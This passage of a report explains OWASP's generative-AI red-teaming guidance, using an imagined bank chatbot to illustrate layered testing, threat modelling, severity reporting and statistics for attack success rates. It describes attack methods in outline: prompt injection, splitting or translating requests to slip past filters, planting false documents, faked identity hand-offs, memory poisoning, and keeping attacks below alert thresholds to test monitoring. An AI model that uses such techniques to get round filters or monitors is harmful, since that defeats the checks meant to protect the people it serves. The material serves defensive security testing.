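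OWASP also publishes quarterly collections of incidents. The one for April to June 2026 has six cases involving AI integrations, coding tools and agents that operate a web browser. Because OWASP selected the cases, they can't be used to estimate a rate either.

The guide offers less evidence for its claims about groups of agents. For insecure communication between agents, Sotiropoulos gives a scenario in which an attacker registers a fake agent and the others accept it. For cascading failures, he imagines a security agent that mistakes harmless traffic for a coordinated attack. Other agents trust the alert and begin shutting down parts of the company's network, causing an outage. The slide's explanation of how cascades arise is nearly identical to the one for memory poisoning, apparently because of a copying error.

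Both scenarios are plausible. A red team could test the second by sending a false alert through a copy of the system and recording which agents acted on it, which questioned it, and how long a person took to step in.

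## How an organization should set up a red-teaming program

Running a test like that takes a copy of the system, people who understand it and a manager who will act on the result. Sankar and Dunn had these practical needs in mind when they set out to add the "how" to the Top 10's "what". A bank can learn about prompt injection from the list, but still has to decide who tests for it, how often, and how many failures are too many.

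They planned a short overview for security chiefs and architects new to the subject. Regulators, senior executives and security architects would get guidelines, with checklists for governance and regulation. Engineers who run generative AI systems would get best practices, and developers would get metrics, datasets, test prompts and help interpreting results. Dunn wanted material that people could read quickly because "we're all speed reading".

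OWASP's guide combines most of this in one document, with a quick start at the front and the metrics and tools in appendices. It has no regulatory checklist. The description of Sankar's episode of OWASP's podcast includes none of his advice on mature programs, so the guide has the fullest program with his name on it.

### Choosing the applications and the team

An organization first needs an inventory of the language models it uses, because employees may have adopted some without telling anyone. The guide recommends starting small, with the applications that matter most to the business or handle sensitive data. Under this approach, the organization would test a customer-facing chatbot, or anything that triggers business actions, before a program that sorts text into categories.

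The contributors also suggest that internal applications may be less risky than public ones. Testing public applications first is reasonable, since fewer strangers can reach an internal system. But the Copilot exploits they cite involved an assistant that companies use internally, so a bank shouldn't leave its employees' assistant until last just because customers never see it.

The choice of what to test also limits what the team can find. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* gives the example of a bank that must decide whether to test its building's locks or its employees' resistance to deception. Lockpicks help test the locks, but they would look suspicious to employees the team is trying to deceive. If the tools don't match the bank's priorities, the test may give it a false sense of security.

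For a first exercise, the guide recommends AI engineers, security experts and, if possible, specialists in ethics or compliance. A mature program has, at a minimum, partners in information security, incident response, enterprise risk, and model risk management (the department that checks the models a company relies on). The guide also recommends including legal staff, ethics and governance teams, AI safety researchers, the application's developers and the business managers who own it.

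One of their examples shows why technical staff aren't enough. A team testing a carmaker's Japanese chatbot asked about the legal blood alcohol limit in English and in Japanese. When asked in English, the chatbot answered from the laws of English-speaking countries, which was wrong for a driver in Japan. A tester who worked in only one language couldn't have compared the two answers.

Before testing starts, everyone agrees on rules of engagement: which systems are off limits, which tools the testers may use, how they must handle data, and how to stop the exercise and restore the system if something breaks. The red team usually leaves the repairs to the organization's defenders.

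### Modelling the threats

Threat modelling means working out how a system could fail before testing whether it does. The contributors borrow four questions from the *Threat Modeling Manifesto*: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good enough job? For the imaginary bank's chatbot, the answer to the first question is a diagram of the model, the documents it retrieves, the account database and the employees who take over difficult conversations. An answer to the second might be that a customer obtains someone else's balance.

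Some of the advice at this stage suits a company that builds its own models better than a bank that rents one. The contributors want testers to investigate the model's architecture, down to its number of layers, through its public interface. A supplier will often keep such details secret, and the bank can test for a leaked balance without them. The contributors also advise choosing scenarios that are meaningful to the people responsible for the risk, which is more useful. A branch manager will understand a leaked balance much more easily than a successful "instruction collision attack", an item on the guide's checklists.

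### One chatbot through four layers

The guide divides testing into four layers: the model, its implementation, the whole system, and its use at runtime. An attempt to get another customer's balance takes a different form at each layer.

At the first layer, testers examine the model without the bank's safeguards. They might give it an invented list of customers and balances, tell it to discuss only one customer, and then ask about another while claiming to work in the fraud department. They also test for bias and toxic language, and check where the model came from and whether its files contain malware. If the bank rents the model, it has to rely on the supplier for much of this, including the security of the training data.

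The second layer adds the bank's standing instructions, filters and retrieved documents. The testers repeat the request, spread it over several messages or translate it into a language the filter handles badly. They also plant false documents in a copy of the chatbot's document store. A trick that worked at the first layer may fail here because a filter catches the answer.

The third layer covers the software around the model. Testers mainly check whether the account database itself verifies that the logged-in customer owns the account. If it does, even an attacker who completely fools the chatbot can't see another customer's balance. If the database relies on the chatbot to request the right account, better instructions to the model won't fix the problem. Testers also look for ways to run up the bank's computing bill, which the contributors call "denial of wallet".

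At the fourth layer, the team tests how people and business processes interact with the chatbot. Suppose the attacker gets the chatbot to pass the conversation to a call-centre employee, with a summary that marks the customer's identity as proven. The employee trusts the summary and reads out the balance. The bank has lost the data even though the database check worked. The contributors list over-reliance on AI and hand-offs between AI and staff among the things to test at this layer.

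Testing in layers helps the bank decide where to put a fix. If testers find a weakness in the model, they can repeat the attack on the whole system to see whether other controls contain it. A bank that stopped after the first layer might spend months retraining a model to prevent a leak that the database already blocks. Some tests can also skip the model. For example, it may be quicker to test a content filter with offensive text that testers write themselves than to get the model to produce it.

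An organization would check the model's origin when acquiring it, look for data tampering during training, and attack the runtime controls once the application is in use, rather than testing the layers all at once or in strict order.

### Reporting and retesting

The contributors suggest four levels of severity, which each organization can adapt. Critical findings need immediate attention, high ones need a rapid response, medium ones need a planned fix, and low ones only need tracking. At the bank, a leaked balance would be critical. Consistently worse answers for customers who write in a particular dialect could be high, because the guide puts significant ethical impacts at that level.

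Each finding comes with the test case, the evidence, an assessment of the impact and a recommended fix. The contributors write that getting serious findings to senior managers quickly may be the most important test of a mature program. After the fix, the team should repeat other tests as well as the failed attack, since a stricter filter that protects balances might also stop customers from asking about their own.

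The contributors propose measuring success by the number and severity of vulnerabilities, but these are hard to interpret. A falling number could mean that the chatbot has improved or that the testers have run out of ideas. They partly recognize this and say the real measure is whether the exercise effectively tested the planned uses and attacks.

### Why secure development comes first

According to the guide, AI red teaming has "limited value" in an organization without the foundations of secure software development. The contributors make this claim without explanation at the end of a list about detecting attacks, but the chatbot suggests two reasons for it.

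If a bank's account database doesn't check who is requesting data, an ordinary code review should find the flaw for less money than hiring specialists to discover it through a chatbot. Unless the bank records which model, instructions and documents were in use during a red-team test, its engineers may not be able to reproduce a failure or tell whether they have fixed it.

Sankar and Dunn make much the same point in the appendix to their proposal, so Sankar probably accepts it. The point is somewhat at odds with the guide's other recommendation, to begin red teaming early in development. A bank with weak basic security could still run a small exercise to show managers what is wrong, but it should probably spend most of the money on access controls and code review.

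### Why pass or fail is not enough

OWASP's *AI Red Teaming* places AI systems on a "spectrum of compliance" because a model's answers vary. The same attack may fail once and work later with no change to the software, so testers have to repeat each attack and report how often it works.

OWASP's guide gives the example of a prompt that succeeds after 15 attempts, which testers should flag as a potential vulnerability. However, an attack that works 5% of the time has only about a 54% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 tries, so testers who stopped there would miss it nearly half the time, while a patient attacker could keep trying.

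Rates also help show whether a change has made a system worse. In an example with invented numbers, the bank's testers make 500 attempts to get the chatbot to state a false fee, and 10 succeed. Developers then change the software that retrieves documents, and 25 of another 500 attempts succeed.

- Failure rate before the change: 10 ÷ 500 = 2%
- Failure rate after the change: 25 ÷ 500 = 5%
- Difference: 3 percentage points

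To see whether chance could explain the difference, suppose the change had no effect. The best estimate of the failure rate is then the combined one, 35 ÷ 1,000, or 3.5%. Two batches of 500 would still differ a little by luck, and the standard error measures the typical size of that difference:

√(0.035 × 0.965 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 0.0116, or 1.16 percentage points

Dividing the difference by the standard error gives z = 0.03 ÷ 0.0116, or about 2.6. If the change had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear in about one in a hundred comparisons. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, and the developers should look at what they changed. The size of the increase is less certain, because the results are consistent with anything from about 0.7 to 5.3 points.

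The number of runs matters a great deal. The same rates from only 100 runs before the change and 100 after it, with 2 failures and then 5, would give a z of only about 1.2, and luck could easily account for the difference. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. If the testers asked 50 questions ten times each, one badly handled question could produce ten failures, and the evidence would be weaker than the same z from independent runs.

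### Thresholds and weekly assessment

The calculation shows that the chatbot has probably become worse, but whether a 5% failure rate is acceptable depends on the harm. The bank might tolerate that rate for questions about branch opening hours but not for questions about fees, and even one confirmed leak of another customer's balance would be unacceptable. Likewise, according to the guide, one successful prompt injection may indicate a vulnerability, though testers should check whether they can reproduce it.

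The guide calls for the model-risk, legal, risk and security departments to agree on thresholds together. It is best to set them before seeing the results, because a team with a launch date to meet will find it easy to decide afterwards that a result such as 5% is acceptable. The guide doesn't suggest any numbers, but its contributors promised to add guidance on thresholds later.

Because models and their surroundings keep changing, the contributors recommend frequent assessment, "ideally weekly or even more often". They mention a master's thesis in which adding document retrieval made a model more factual but less emotionally intelligent, even though the model itself had not changed. A bank that tested only for accuracy would have missed the drop in emotional intelligence.

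Weekly testing also produces false alarms. If the bank investigates whenever z exceeds about 2, chance alone will trigger an investigation in roughly one test in twenty, which is two or three a year for one measure and about one a week for twenty measures. A stricter cut-off would reduce false alarms but miss more small deteriorations.

People can't repeat hundreds of attacks by hand every week, so most of this work has to be automated. The contributors warn that automated tools vary widely in how well they judge results, and they want people to check for mislabelled cases. In the illustration, people would read the 35 apparent failures and a sample of the apparent successes.

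### Where monitoring begins

Monitoring means watching the live system as customers use it. The contributors say that setting it up is not the red team's job. They say that finding poor answers can be red teaming, but detecting a decline over time belongs to monitoring. Weekly assessment falls between the two, because it uses the red team's attacks to detect a decline.

The red team tests whether the monitoring works. If it sends the bank's chatbot a series of prompt injections and nobody receives an alert, that is an important finding, even if every injection failed. The team can also keep each attack below the level that triggers an alert and see whether anyone notices the unusual number of attacks.

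The guide lists several warning signs to monitor, including very long messages, unusually long sessions and prompts in languages that safeguards handle poorly. Most people who do these things are ordinary customers, so an alert should lead someone to investigate, not to block the account. Monitoring also creates a risk, because customers type private information into chatbots and a log of every prompt is another place where a thief could find it.

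### Costs and missing evidence

The whole program would be expensive. The core team alone needs skills ranging from adversarial machine learning to social science and technical writing, and few small companies have employees with all of those skills. A small company can hire outsiders or, as the quick start recommends, limit the work to one important application.

The guide's checklists for the four layers contain more than 200 tasks, with little indication of which matter most. Some, such as studying a system's power consumption for clues about its workings, are irrelevant to a bank that rents its model. The guide doesn't explain another item, "thermal/mechanical prompt attacks". The contributors admit that they offer a "concise list of techniques rather than fully fleshed-out methodologies", though they think it may be enough for many organizations. OWASP's meeting slides show that the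 group planned to cover individual scenarios in depth later.

A more serious gap is the lack of evidence that such programs reduce harm. The guide describes the practices of five unnamed AI organizations but doesn't compare their incidents before and after adopting them. Many of its governance metrics, such as the number of tests completed each week, measure activity. A bank could double its weekly tests without preventing any wrong fees. Comparing incidents at similar organizations with and without a program would provide better evidence, but organizations with a program may detect more incidents, which would make them look worse.

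The case for the program therefore rests mostly on reasoning and on individual failures that testers have found. That is enough to justify testing a chatbot with access to customers' accounts, but it doesn't show that a bank needs every department and task in the guide.

### The 2026 vendor criteria and manual

For organizations that can't do their own red teaming, OWASP published *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* in February 2026. The document separates simple systems, such as chatbots, from advanced ones that use tools or several agents, and aims to help buyers recognize superficial "jailbreak-only" services.

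According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, good signs in a vendor include attacks that run over several messages, results the vendor can reproduce, and human checks of serious findings. Warning signs include stock jailbreaks presented as original work, promises of complete coverage, and scores the vendor can't explain. Buyers should also ask how long the vendor keeps their data and whether it passes any to other model providers.

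usd's *OWASP “Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0”* (2026), a review by a German company that sells security tests, found the criteria useful but too general. It objected that a supposedly simple chatbot may handle sensitive data or trigger business actions, as the bank's does. It also thought that the criteria emphasized automated tools too much and neglected the websites, apps and permissions around the model. usd has an interest in recommending expert testers, and the criteria do ask for human verification. Its last point is still a good reason for a buyer to ask vendors which of the guide's four layers they will test.

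OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), released on 20 October, supplies more of the missing procedure. It sets out eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, mapping the attack surface, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. A team can use the guide's layers to decide where to look and these phases to order the work.

NeuralTrust described the July draft in more detail. In the persistence phase, testers check whether an attack can outlast a single conversation, for example by corrupting an agent's memory. The draft's metrics include pass@k, which generally means the share of cases in which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. This accounts for attackers who keep trying. In the last phase, the team pairs each confirmed attack with a way of detecting it and adds the attack to the tests that run after every software change. At the bank, if a request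 for someone else's balance succeeded, the team would create a monitoring rule and a permanent test for it.

OWASP's web pages for the criteria and the manual don't list any contributors. Help Net Security, usd and NeuralTrust don't mention Sankar in their accounts either, so there is no good basis for attributing any part of the two documents to him.
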